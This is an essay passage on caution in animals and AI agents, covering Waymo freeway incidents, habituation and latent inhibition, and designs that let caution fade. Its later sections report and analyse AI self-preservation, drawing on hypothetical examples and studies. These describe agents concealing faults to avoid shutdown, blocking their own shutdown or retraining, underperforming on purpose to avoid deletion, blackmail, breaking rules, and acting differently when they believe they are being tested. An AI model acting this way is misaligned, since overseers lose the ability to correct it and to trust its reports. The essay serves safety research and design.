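On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

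By then, Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with construction closures. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* had already described 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp closure signs at closed freeway work zones, and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles refers to "recurring incursions" that continued after Waymo took corrective action. The cars may have failed to recognize the closures, or recognized them and planned a bad route. Either would be a fault in handling a known hazard, so greater wariness of novelty might not have helped. Still, a car that slowed down as soon as it was uncertain, like the warehouse robot described earlier, would have had more time to identify what was ahead.

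The cars have also had trouble when familiar cues were missing. During a blackout in San Francisco, they could not operate without working traffic signals and had to come off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. More caution might not have solved the problem, because a car that stops at every dark intersection blocks traffic.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a reduction of 81%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that such comparisons require laborious adjustments because driverless cars and human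 drivers have different crash-reporting rules. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not reflect how safe its current cars are.

The record also contains little evidence about freeway construction. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, so freeway miles are probably a small part of the total. Even with more freeway miles, a car could be far safer than human drivers on average and still handle closures badly, because rare situations have little effect on an average.

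### Testing for caution toward novelty

The latency test is informative because it includes a control trial, which the Claude and Waymo incidents lack. Reports of failures do not show how often Claude stopped at a restriction or how often Waymo's cars avoided a closure. The UK exercise had a known number of runs, but it did not compare familiar situations with unfamiliar ones.

A latency test for a software agent could be simple. Experimenters would ask the agent to free up disk space and give it permission to delete any folder. They would change only one folder between versions of the test:

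- The agent created the folder itself and nothing has changed since.
- The agent has never encountered the folder.
- The agent created the folder, but someone has since replaced its contents.
- The agent created the folder, and its label says that it holds payroll records.

The folder would be safe to delete in every version, and the experimenters would count how often the agent looked inside or asked someone before deleting it. Extra checks would show caution toward novelty if the agent had never encountered the folder, a response to surprise if the folder had been altered, and a response to the stakes if it was the payroll folder. An agent might check the payroll folder carefully and delete the unfamiliar one at once. Han and colleagues' variance penalty might not help such an agent, because its networks could all assign the same value to any given action on the unfamiliar folder.

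## Whether caution can be relaxed safely: habituation and latent inhibition

Caution about novelty fades as things become familiar, so an agent that checks an unfamiliar folder on its first day may delete a similar one without looking a month later. Some fading is necessary, because an agent that asked about the same folder every morning would soon be useless. But an agent that relaxes after mere exposure treats familiarity as evidence of safety. It might stop checking a folder because it has seen the name a hundred times in a list, even though that shows nothing about what deleting the folder would do. Animals have the same problem, and they relax in several ways, some of which depend more on evidence of safety than others.

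### How a response fades

Habituation is the decline of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. The standard definition, which Rankin and colleagues updated in 2009, excludes any decline caused by tired senses or muscles (quoted in *Habituation to pain*). *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) gives the example of a person who no longer notices their bedside clock ticking, but who lies awake listening to it when they take it along to sleep on the sofa.

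Habituation is specific to the stimulus, whereas fatigue would weaken the response to everything. In *Horse Behavior, Physiology and Emotions during Habituation to a Treadmill*, horses flared their nostrils less and less as they got used to a series of obstacles. When the researchers introduced a treadmill, the horses flared them more than they had at the beginning.

A habituated response also recovers, at least partly, if the stimulus is absent for a while, which is called spontaneous recovery. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response then fades faster with each new series of exposures to the stimulus.

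A disturbance can also bring back a habituated response. Stahlman (2011) habituated crabs to a simulated visual predator until they stopped withdrawing from it. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels made no difference, but after a 50-second noise at 95 decibels the crabs withdrew again. The noise was unrelated to the predator, so the crabs must have kept the ability to respond while habituated.

Loss of neophobia looks much like habituation. Rats eat more of a food if they have tasted it before. But in experiments that Hall and Rodríguez review in *Habituation and Conditioning*, one taste of a new flavor reduced a rat's caution less if another new flavor followed soon afterwards. A familiar second flavor did not interfere. Hall and Rodríguez warn that neophobia may decline for several reasons at once, and a rat that tastes a food and stays well has also learned something about the food's effects.

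### Why extinguished fear comes back

Habituation weakens a response that the animal had from the start, whereas extinction weakens one that it learned. For example, after a shock has followed a tone several times, a rat freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing.

*The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways a learned fear can return after extinction, even though influential theories of learning treated extinction as unlearning. The fear can return after time has passed, after a shock without the tone, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the shock brings back more fear if the animal receives it in the place where it is later tested.

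Fear can also return in a place the animal has never visited. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* attributes this to extinction leaving the fear memory intact and adding a second memory, in which the tone means safety. The tone is now ambiguous, and the animal relies on its surroundings to interpret it. The safety memory depends more than the fear memory on the place where the animal formed it, so in a new place the animal tends to act on the fear memory.

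This looks like a sensible precaution, because evidence that a thing is harmless in one place may not hold in another. But it may not have evolved as one. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that the same return occurs after animals learn to expect something pleasant. What an animal learns second about a stimulus may depend more on context than what it learns first, whether or not it concerns safety.

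Habituation also sometimes depends on context. Dissegna and colleagues count drug tolerance as a form of habituation, and describe rats that became tolerant to morphine in one place but lost much of that tolerance when they received the drug in another. Habituation of other responses, such as the startle at a loud noise, does not depend on context. Some apparent cases of context dependence have a simpler cause. In one experiment, rats that had stopped turning toward a flashing light began to do so again in a new place, but not if they had explored the place beforehand. The unfamiliar place had probably made them warier of everything.

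### Harmless encounters slow later learning

Habituation and extinction reduce an animal's existing caution, while latent inhibition makes the animal slower to become cautious later. An animal that has met a stimulus many times without consequence takes longer to learn that the stimulus now predicts something.

Lubow and Moore demonstrated latent inhibition in 1959. According to *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018), animals that had met one stimulus ten times with no consequence then needed 26 trials to learn a response to it, compared with 19 for a stimulus they had not met before.

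Latent inhibition can greatly reduce learned fear. Albrecht and Stork (2012), in *Are NCAM deficient mice an animal model for schizophrenia?*, played a harmless tone 40 times to 12 normal mice over two days. On the third day, a mild shock followed the tone three times. When the mice heard the tone again a day later, they froze for 13.0% of the time. Mice that had spent the earlier sessions in the same box without any tone froze for 37.7%, and mice that had heard a different tone froze for 39.9%. The small difference between the two control groups suggests that only familiarity with that particular tone mattered.

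The effect can also be brief. In *Frequency Tuning in the Behaving Mouse*, de Hoz and Nelken (2014) kept mice in a cage with a drinking corner where a tone played during each visit. For five days, a second tone played on about one visit in six and had no consequence. After that, a mouse that reached for water during a tone of 13,340 hertz got a puff of air instead. Over the first day of air puffs, mice that had already heard this tone avoided reaching for water on 70% of the visits when it played, compared with 83% for mice that had heard a much lower tone.

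De Hoz and Nelken report that the effect had practically disappeared after 12 hours, although they also give a 12.5% deficit by the 18th hour. They counted both times from the start of punishment, so the mice recovered by experiencing the new danger several times, not just by waiting. A puff of air does no lasting harm, but an animal that meets a predator may not survive to learn from the experience.

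Familiarity also spread to similar sounds. Mice that had heard a tone a quarter of an octave lower were at least as slow to learn, even though mice in the same apparatus could distinguish tones only 4 to 7% apart. An animal can therefore be slow to learn that a stimulus is dangerous because a similar one was safe, even if it can tell the two apart. The mice that wrongly trusted a familiar tone were first exposed to harm. They then became warier of the tone that was still safe, and stayed so for days, which made them miss drinks.

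### Attention that follows surprise

In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals pay attention to a stimulus when its consequences have recently surprised them. In the original rule, as described in *The ecology of human fear*, attention equals the size of the last prediction error. One uneventful encounter would then remove all attention, and one surprise would restore it. The rule could therefore explain a delay in learning of only about one trial, far less than the seven extra trials in Lubow and Moore's experiment.

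A later version, set out in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, averages the last error with earlier attention. With numbers chosen for illustration, it becomes

attention = 0.2 × size of last error + 0.8 × previous attention

new expectation = old expectation + 0.5 × attention × error

Suppose a mouse's attention to a tone starts at 1, and the mouse expects nothing to follow the tone. Nothing does, so there is no prediction error, and attention falls by a fifth with each tone. It is 0.80 after one tone, 0.64 after two and 0.11 after ten. A shock, given a value of 1, then begins to follow every tone. The table compares this mouse with one that had never heard the tone before the shocks began.

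| Shock | Attention, familiar tone | Expected harm afterwards | Attention, new tone | Expected harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The first mouse is hardly attending to the tone, so the first shock barely changes what it expects. That shock restores some of its attention, so it learns more from the second. It needs four shocks to expect as much harm as the other mouse does after one. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* simulated a similar rule and found the same slow start.

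Hall later revised this account with Gabriel Rodríguez. In the example above, the mouse expects nothing from the start, but Hall and Rodríguez think that a new stimulus makes an animal expect something to follow, either innately or because most things it has met before had consequences. Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2021) explain in *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning* that each uneventful encounter contradicts this expectation, much as in extinction. The animal learns that nothing follows, and its attention falls because that prediction keeps coming true. If the stimulus later signals danger, this is hard to learn because the animal is paying little attention and has a contrary belief to overcome.

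The revised account fits neophobia better because, under it, the animal has a reason to be wary at the first encounter. However, the animal expects only that something will happen, and the event could be pleasant.

Hall and Rodríguez also use an older distinction between two reactions to a new stimulus, "what is it?" and "what happens next?" The first fades as the animal gets to know the stimulus, but the second fades only when the animal knows what follows it. In one experiment they review, rats gradually stopped turning toward a light that nothing followed. They also turned less over time when food always followed the light. When food followed the light at random half the time, they kept turning toward it, although it was just as familiar.

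### Inattention or a fair average

Slow learning about a danger after many harmless encounters isn't necessarily a mistake. Byrom and colleagues point out that an animal may be averaging over everything it has experienced. If it has heard a tone ten times without harm and once with a shock, a shock has followed the tone 9% of the time. For an animal that has heard the tone only once, with a shock, the rate is 100%. Averaging is reasonable if the shock was a fluke, but if the tone has begun to signal shocks, the animal will underestimate the danger. The rigid hazard beliefs of the timid mice described earlier would cause the opposite delay, making them slow to learn that something is safe.

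Such a delay may protect people from needless fear. Studies of people's dental histories, cited in *Study protocol of an investigation of attention and prediction error* (Seligman, Geers and colleagues, 2023), suggest that uneventful visits before a painful one make a lasting fear of dentists less likely. Those studies did not control who had which visits. The protocol describes an experiment to test the idea but reports no results.

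The evidence for latent inhibition in humans is generally weak. Byrom and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of adults and found that 52 reported slower responses to a familiar stimulus, but none showed that exposure alone was the cause. In 39 of the studies, people did another task during the exposure, such as counting syllables. They may have learned to ignore the stimulus because it distracted them, and then been slow to attend to it again.

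Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure*, removed that task. In their video game, 56 students defended a space station, and a red light came to signal an attack. Students who had seen the red light seven times without an attack prepared less for attacks than students who had seen no lights. But students who had seen only lights of other colors were also slower for part of the game, so the effect was not clearly specific to the red light. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between groups.

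A second experiment, on 60 people, bears more directly on whether people treat a familiar signal as a sign of safety. Everyone learned that a yellow light signaled an attack, and then saw the yellow and red lights together. If they took the familiar red light to mean safety, they should have prepared less for the attack. People who had earlier seen the red light with a different new light each time did prepare less, but those who had seen it alone did not reliably do so.

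Hall and Rodríguez's account predicts this result, because each new light would renew the expectation that something would happen, and the red light was present each time nothing happened. If they are right, a person learns safety from an uneventful encounter only to the extent that they expected an event. The 2021 study found the same result in rats, using flavors, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the game.

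### Relaxing in company

Animals can also lose their neophobia through social influence. Many of the species that most often invent new ways to feed are wary of new objects and foods, which is puzzling because an animal can't find a use for something it avoids. These species seem to overcome their wariness by joining companions or watching experienced animals. Captive animals may be bolder than wild ones partly because they take cues from people, as Heinrich suspected of his hand-reared ravens.

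A bird can get different kinds of reassurance from joining other birds and from watching them. Joining a flock at a strange carcass makes it safer if a predator can catch only one of them, but teaches it nothing about the carcass. If it instead watches a companion eat and sees it healthy the next day, it has evidence, at no risk to itself, that the carcass is safe to eat.

Artificial agents could share records in the same way, so that each one would not have to test everything itself. The records would have to include outcomes, because if a hundred agents skip a check because the others skipped it, their agreement is no evidence that the check is unnecessary. Copies of one agent also share its blind spots, so a hundred approvals from them may provide little more evidence than one.

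### Exposure and outcomes in an artificial agent

The simplest way to make an agent's caution fade is to tie it to a novelty score, such as

novelty = 1 ÷ √(number of encounters)

After 100 encounters the score is 0.1, even if the encounters tested nothing or some ended badly. The score reflects how familiar the stimulus is but not what tends to follow it.

A score based on a world model's prediction error has a similar flaw, because harm can be predictable. If an agent's backup corrupts one file every night, the model will learn to predict the corruption, and its error will fall toward zero while the damage continues.

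Slow change is also a problem for any model that keeps learning. Suppose an agent supervises a tank that normally stays at 60°C and becomes dangerous at 90°C. After each hourly reading, the model moves its prediction halfway toward that reading, and the agent pauses if a reading differs from the prediction by more than 3 degrees. If the tank warms by half a degree an hour, the prediction never lags by more than 1 degree. The tank reaches 90°C after 60 hours without the agent pausing, even though a sudden, harmless jump from 60°C to 65°C would have made it pause.

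The driving system with an adjustable fear threshold partly has this problem, because small recent errors make it less likely to hand over control. In the tank example, a frozen copy of the original model would help. Its prediction would stay at 60°C, so the agent would pause once the tank passed 63°C. People would have to update the copy whenever they changed the temperature on purpose.

A better rule for relaxing would draw on what animals do well and leave out what they do badly:

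1. The agent counts an encounter as evidence only if it acted, harm was possible, and it checked the result.
2. It keeps a separate record for each action and context, because a folder that is safe to read may not be safe to delete.
3. It becomes cautious again after a harm, a credible warning or a change of context, and keeps its record of past dangers.
4. It goes on monitoring results after it has stopped pausing.

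The fourth rule lets caution fade while limiting the decline in attention that accompanies it in the Pearce-Hall model. If attention in the earlier example could never fall below 0.5, the first shock would raise expected harm to 0.25 instead of 0.05. An agent could then stop asking permission for a routine action and still learn quickly the first time that action went wrong.

The next table applies both approaches to an agent that clears disk space.

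| Event | Score based on encounters | Rule based on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists a folder 100 times | Caution falls by 90% | No change |
| It deletes 20 temporary folders and confirms that nothing broke | Caution falls | Caution falls for temporary folders on that server |
| It moves to another company's server | Caution stays low if the folders look alike | Caution returns |
| Another agent reports losing data this way | No change | Caution returns |

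Renewed caution after every move would slow the agent down, but it need not discard its earlier experience. Animals habituate faster with each new series of exposures, and an agent could likewise require fewer safe outcomes on the fifth server than on the first, provided the earlier servers had given consistent results.

The designer must still decide what counts as the same context. If the definition is too narrow, the agent treats every folder as a separate context and never relaxes, but if it is too broad, the agent makes the same error as the mice that treated two distinguishable tones alike. The agent also needs a safe way to observe the outcomes of its actions, such as working on a copy, or it could stay cautious as long as the timid mice did.

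Safe outcomes are also weak evidence against rare harms. If an action causes a disaster 1% of the time, an agent has about a 37% chance of performing it 100 times without one. The agent should keep some precaution, such as a backup, for actions that could do severe damage, however good its record is.

Harm may also be delayed. If the agent deletes a folder that the payroll system reads once a month, nothing will break for weeks, and a check the next morning will record a safe outcome. The agent should keep a copy of the folder and wait until after the next payday to count the deletion as safe.

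## Whether caution requires self-preservation

The main argument against copying the self-protective part of animal caution is that it would give an agent a reason to hide harm it has done. For example, an agent that waits until after payday to count a deletion as safe may find that the deletion did harm. Reporting this could lead its owner to restrict it, retrain it or shut it down, which an agent that values its own continuation has a reason to avoid.

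An animal bears most of the harm that its caution prevents. A raven that misjudges a carcass may die, so fear for itself makes it careful about the right things. An agent's mistakes mostly harm other people. If it deletes a folder that the payroll system needs, employees go unpaid and the agent loses nothing. Stopping or correcting the agent is often safest for those people, but it is the worst outcome for an agent that values its own continuation.

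### A doubt that could lead to shutdown

Suppose an agent that checks drug doses in a hospital suspects a fault in its own calculations. If it reports the doubt, the staff check the doses and no patient comes to harm, but there is a 20% chance that they shut the agent down. If it proceeds, there is a 5% chance of a harm that the agent values at 200. Its expected costs are

reporting = 20% × value it gives its survival

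proceeding = 5% × 200 = 10

| Value the agent gives its survival | Cost of reporting | Cost of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Report |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | Report |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | Proceed |

The agent in the last row gives the harm twice as much weight as its own shutdown. It still proceeds, because shutdown is four times as likely. Making it more cautious in general would not help. If it gave every bad outcome 50% more weight, the weighted risks would be 30 for shutdown and 15 for the harm, so it would still proceed.

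### Why leaving the drive out is not enough

An agent that places no value on its own survival may still resist shutdown because it could not complete its task once shut down. The off-switch game addresses this problem. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot that would try to prevent people from turning it off because it could then play no more chess.

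The hospital agent shows the same effect. Suppose it gives its survival no value, but its remaining work is worth 60 by the standard of its goal. If reporting carries a 20% chance of losing that work, the expected loss is 12, which is more than 10, so the agent proceeds without reporting. If another system could do five sixths of the work, shutdown would lose only 10 and the expected loss from reporting would fall to 2, so the agent would report.

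*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The argument is essentially based on counting. If an agent can either shut down for good or move to one of three rooms and stay there, there are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes by reward. Shutdown comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that three quarters is the minimum in a similar example. If the agent had 1,000 possible outcomes, including shutdown, shutdown would come first in only one ranking in 1,000.

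The theorem about shutdown has several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and there are other states where it could stay.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward.
- It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no general reason to avoid shutdown more than any other neighboring state.
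- "Most" goals means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally.

### From theorems to trained models

Trained models rarely follow the optimal policy, and Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading. In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli relax the optimality condition by studying decision-makers that range from optimal to random. They find similar tendencies in many decision-makers whose behavior can be redirected by changing their goal.

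Counting all goals equally is harder to defend, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorem describes what might happen if nobody used judgment in designing an agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but say it may be hard to find one that does not lead to power-seeking.

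Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad cares about other things too and so would not rob a bank to get it. Likewise, an agent that also valued honesty might report its doubt. Thorstad accepts that the agents in the model tend to avoid shutdown, and mainly disputes the further claim that such agents would disempower humanity.

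*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews two other attempts to connect the theory to realistic agents. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires has at most an even chance of choosing what promotes its survival. Clark replies that any goal that takes time to achieve gives the agent a reason to keep running. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argue that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training gives the agent a goal.

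The theory gives good reason to expect agents that pursue long-term goals to have an incentive to preserve themselves, but it does not predict how strongly a particular trained model will respond to that incentive.

### How often agents protect themselves

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in situations like the hospital example. It defines self-preservation as behavior that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent with tools to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own dose checks. An AI model judged each agent's behavior, and a fixed rule checked the agent's tool-use record for the necessary step.

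The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the required step never happened. Rates by model ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across situations, the rate was highest, at 69%, when the agent had to give up access or computing power, and second highest when it had to report its own fault. The rate when it had to accept shutdown was near the middle.

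Zhang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time in 12 of the scenarios. The table shows three of the eight changes. The last two columns count the episodes in which the agent protected itself and gave that reason.

| Condition | Self-preservation blocked the step | Agent cited its own fate | Agent cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Agent faces restriction, not permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
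| Others can cover the agent's work | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Person puts the people at risk first | 17% | 11% | 6% |

Lowering the stakes for the agent cut the share of blocked steps from 24% to 12%, the largest effect of any change. It reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, but not those in which they cited the task. Covering the work reduced the cases in which agents cited the task, but not those in which they cited their own fate. These two kinds of cases resemble the two versions of the hospital agent, one that values its survival and one that values its unfinished work.

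The original scenarios combined eight pressures that the researchers expected to encourage self-preservation, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The definition is also broad. An agent that returned the decision to the person counted as delaying, because the person had already delegated it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases, which contributed to its 61% rate. Zhang and colleagues concede that this can be reasonable, and by the standards of the uncertainty-based proposals it may be proper caution. The simulated person stayed silent after delegating, so an agent that asked for guidance got no answer.

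In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgments instead of their actions. They gave 23 models 1,000 comparisons between an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every comparison twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of comparisons. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

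A model might favor whichever side it is given, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same comparisons as outsiders. The outsiders' verdicts consistently matched those given in the replacement role, but the most biased models often gave different verdicts when cast as the system in use. The bias therefore came mainly from resistance to replacement. It was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better, and in that case an outsider might also keep the old system to avoid the trouble of switching.

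More reasoning reduced the bias. A Qwen3 version that reasons before answering showed it in 33.2% of comparisons, compared with 76.6% for a version that does not. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old model also reduced the bias in both Qwen3 versions, by 9 to 17 percentage points.

A low score does not prove good judgment. In a further test using real models' scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some whose published scores were lower than its own. An agent that accepts replacement this readily is safe to switch off, but its advice about whether to do so is of little use.

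### Goals, imitation and the test setting

If agents resisted only to finish their work, they should have stopped resisting when others could cover it. In SURVAIVAL, agents still cited their own fate in 10% of cases when the work was covered. In another comparison, agents deliberately did badly on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Wanting to finish a task does not easily explain either result.

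Concern for their own fate doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either, since they were evidently willing to protect other things too. They broke the rules to protect an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes, and to protect themselves from one in 51%, though this difference could be chance.

Some of the behavior may come from imitation. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems trained to imitate people could acquire human traits, including self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a result consistent with this. After Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, the share of tests in which it resorted to blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. If stories can reduce the behavior, other stories may have encouraged it, but the drop may have come from the principles instead.

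Unclear instructions also explain part of the resistance to shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to comply, but in only 7 of 100 when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. That looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority than a strong drive to survive. Other models still resisted when the instructions were clear, and Grok 4 did so about 90% of the time.

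Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. Test results could therefore understate the problem. The effect was much smaller in SURVAIVAL. Two models whose reasoning the researchers could read called nearly every episode a probable test, yet showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them.

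Goals, imitation and the test setting probably all contribute to self-preservation, in proportions that differ between models. Comparisons between versions of one test are more reliable than the test's overall rate, because every version shares the same artificial setting. The reasons agents give are weaker evidence. In 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35.

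### Damage as a cost to the owner

A robot with no interest in its own condition might drive down a staircase. This is a reason to give it some kind of self-protection, but the designer can do so by treating damage to the robot as a cost to its owner.

Suppose a robot's shortest route goes down a flight of stairs, where it estimates a 2% chance of a fall that would cost $3,000 in repairs. The expected cost is $60, so the robot should take a detour that costs $4 in lost time. But if a child is about to fall down the stairs, the robot should block the way even at the risk of falling, because an injury to the child is far worse than a repair bill. The vulnerable body that Man and Damasio propose could improve the robot's estimate of damage without giving it a wish to survive.

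Like a penalty for collisions, this cost gives the robot no reason to guard its off switch. If the owner decides to scrap the robot, the cost of damaging it falls to zero. The designer should count only repairs, though, because including the work the robot would have done later makes every shutdown a loss again.

### Caution on someone else's behalf

Parental care shows that caution does not always protect the animal that shows it. A killdeer, a North American plover, puts itself in danger to lure predators away from its nest, dragging one wing as if it were broken.

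In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI. He reasoned that a mother controlled by her baby is the only known case of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun replied that the idea was a simplified version of the built-in objectives and guardrails he had already proposed.

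Hinton's proposal is right to make the agent care about harm to people for their sake. But a parent has to stay alive to look after its young, so caring can also give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. In SURVAIVAL, for example, when a person asked coding agents to uninstall themselves and delete their memory, the agents showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. An agent could have protected the clinic and left the decision with the person just by telling them about the notes.

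Parents also overrule their children. Clark argues that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could not destroy humanity without contradicting that goal, but could still try to reduce people's ability to overrule it. It could do so without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. This supports Li's objection. A caring agent also has to value people's right to stop it, even when it thinks they are wrong.

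### An agent indifferent to its own existence

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, makes the opposite proposal to a survival drive. If two possible situations differ only in whether the agent is running, the agent should follow the rule

difference in value to the agent = difference in how well its goal is achieved

The agent then places no extra value on its own existence. This doesn't necessarily make it reckless, because it still takes into account harm to patients or the cost of a repair.

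In the hospital example, the rule removes the 100 that the first agent gave its survival but not the 60 that the second agent gave its unfinished work. The second agent already satisfies the rule, and it still proceeds without reporting its doubt. Mao accepts this consequence, saying, for example, that an AI that preserves human knowledge may resist an unjustified shutdown for the sake of its goal.

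Mao therefore also proposes rewarding the agent only for what it does within each episode, so that it gains nothing from being present in later ones. The agent could also be rewarded for making way for a better successor. A designer would have to set this reward carefully, because an agent that gained 100 from its own shutdown would gain 20 on average by reporting a doubt it did not have. Mao would also forbid the agent to treat its own existence as a variable when it plans. The hospital agent would then ignore the 12 and report. Mao acknowledges that a capable agent might reason about the same thing under another name, such as "task continuity", and that nobody has shown that the ban would still hold if the agent modified itself.

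Mao bases the design on clinical accounts of suicidal states but leaves out the suffering. People in those states also perceive fewer options, which would be a bad trait in an agent that has to foresee harm. Mao aims to copy only the trait of placing no value on one's own future, but it is unclear whether training on text could separate that from perceiving fewer options.

The experiments so far concern language, not behavior. Mao scored 600 texts from six model variants on five measures, including protectiveness about the self, and found that further training on 500 examples shifted all five in the intended direction. None of the 300 texts from three Claude models showed any protectiveness about the self. Yet when one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, protected itself in SURVAIVAL, the reason it gave most often was its own fate. A model can evidently write about its own end with indifference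 and still resist it. Mao also raises this possibility, warning that training might suppress the expression of a preference without removing it.

### Lowering the cost of reporting

Owners can also change what happens after a report. Suppose the hospital staff respond to some doubts with a pause that loses 5 units of work, and shut the agent down only if they find a serious fault. If a report brings a 20% chance of a pause and a 2% chance of shutdown, the expected loss from reporting is about 3 for the agent that values its survival at 100, counting the lost work, and about 2 for the agent with 60 units of work left, so both now report.

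Results from SURVAIVAL suggest that this could work with some current models. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, blocked steps fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the owner must remain free to shut an agent down permanently, so a milder response to honest reports can reduce but not remove the agent's reason to hide a fault.
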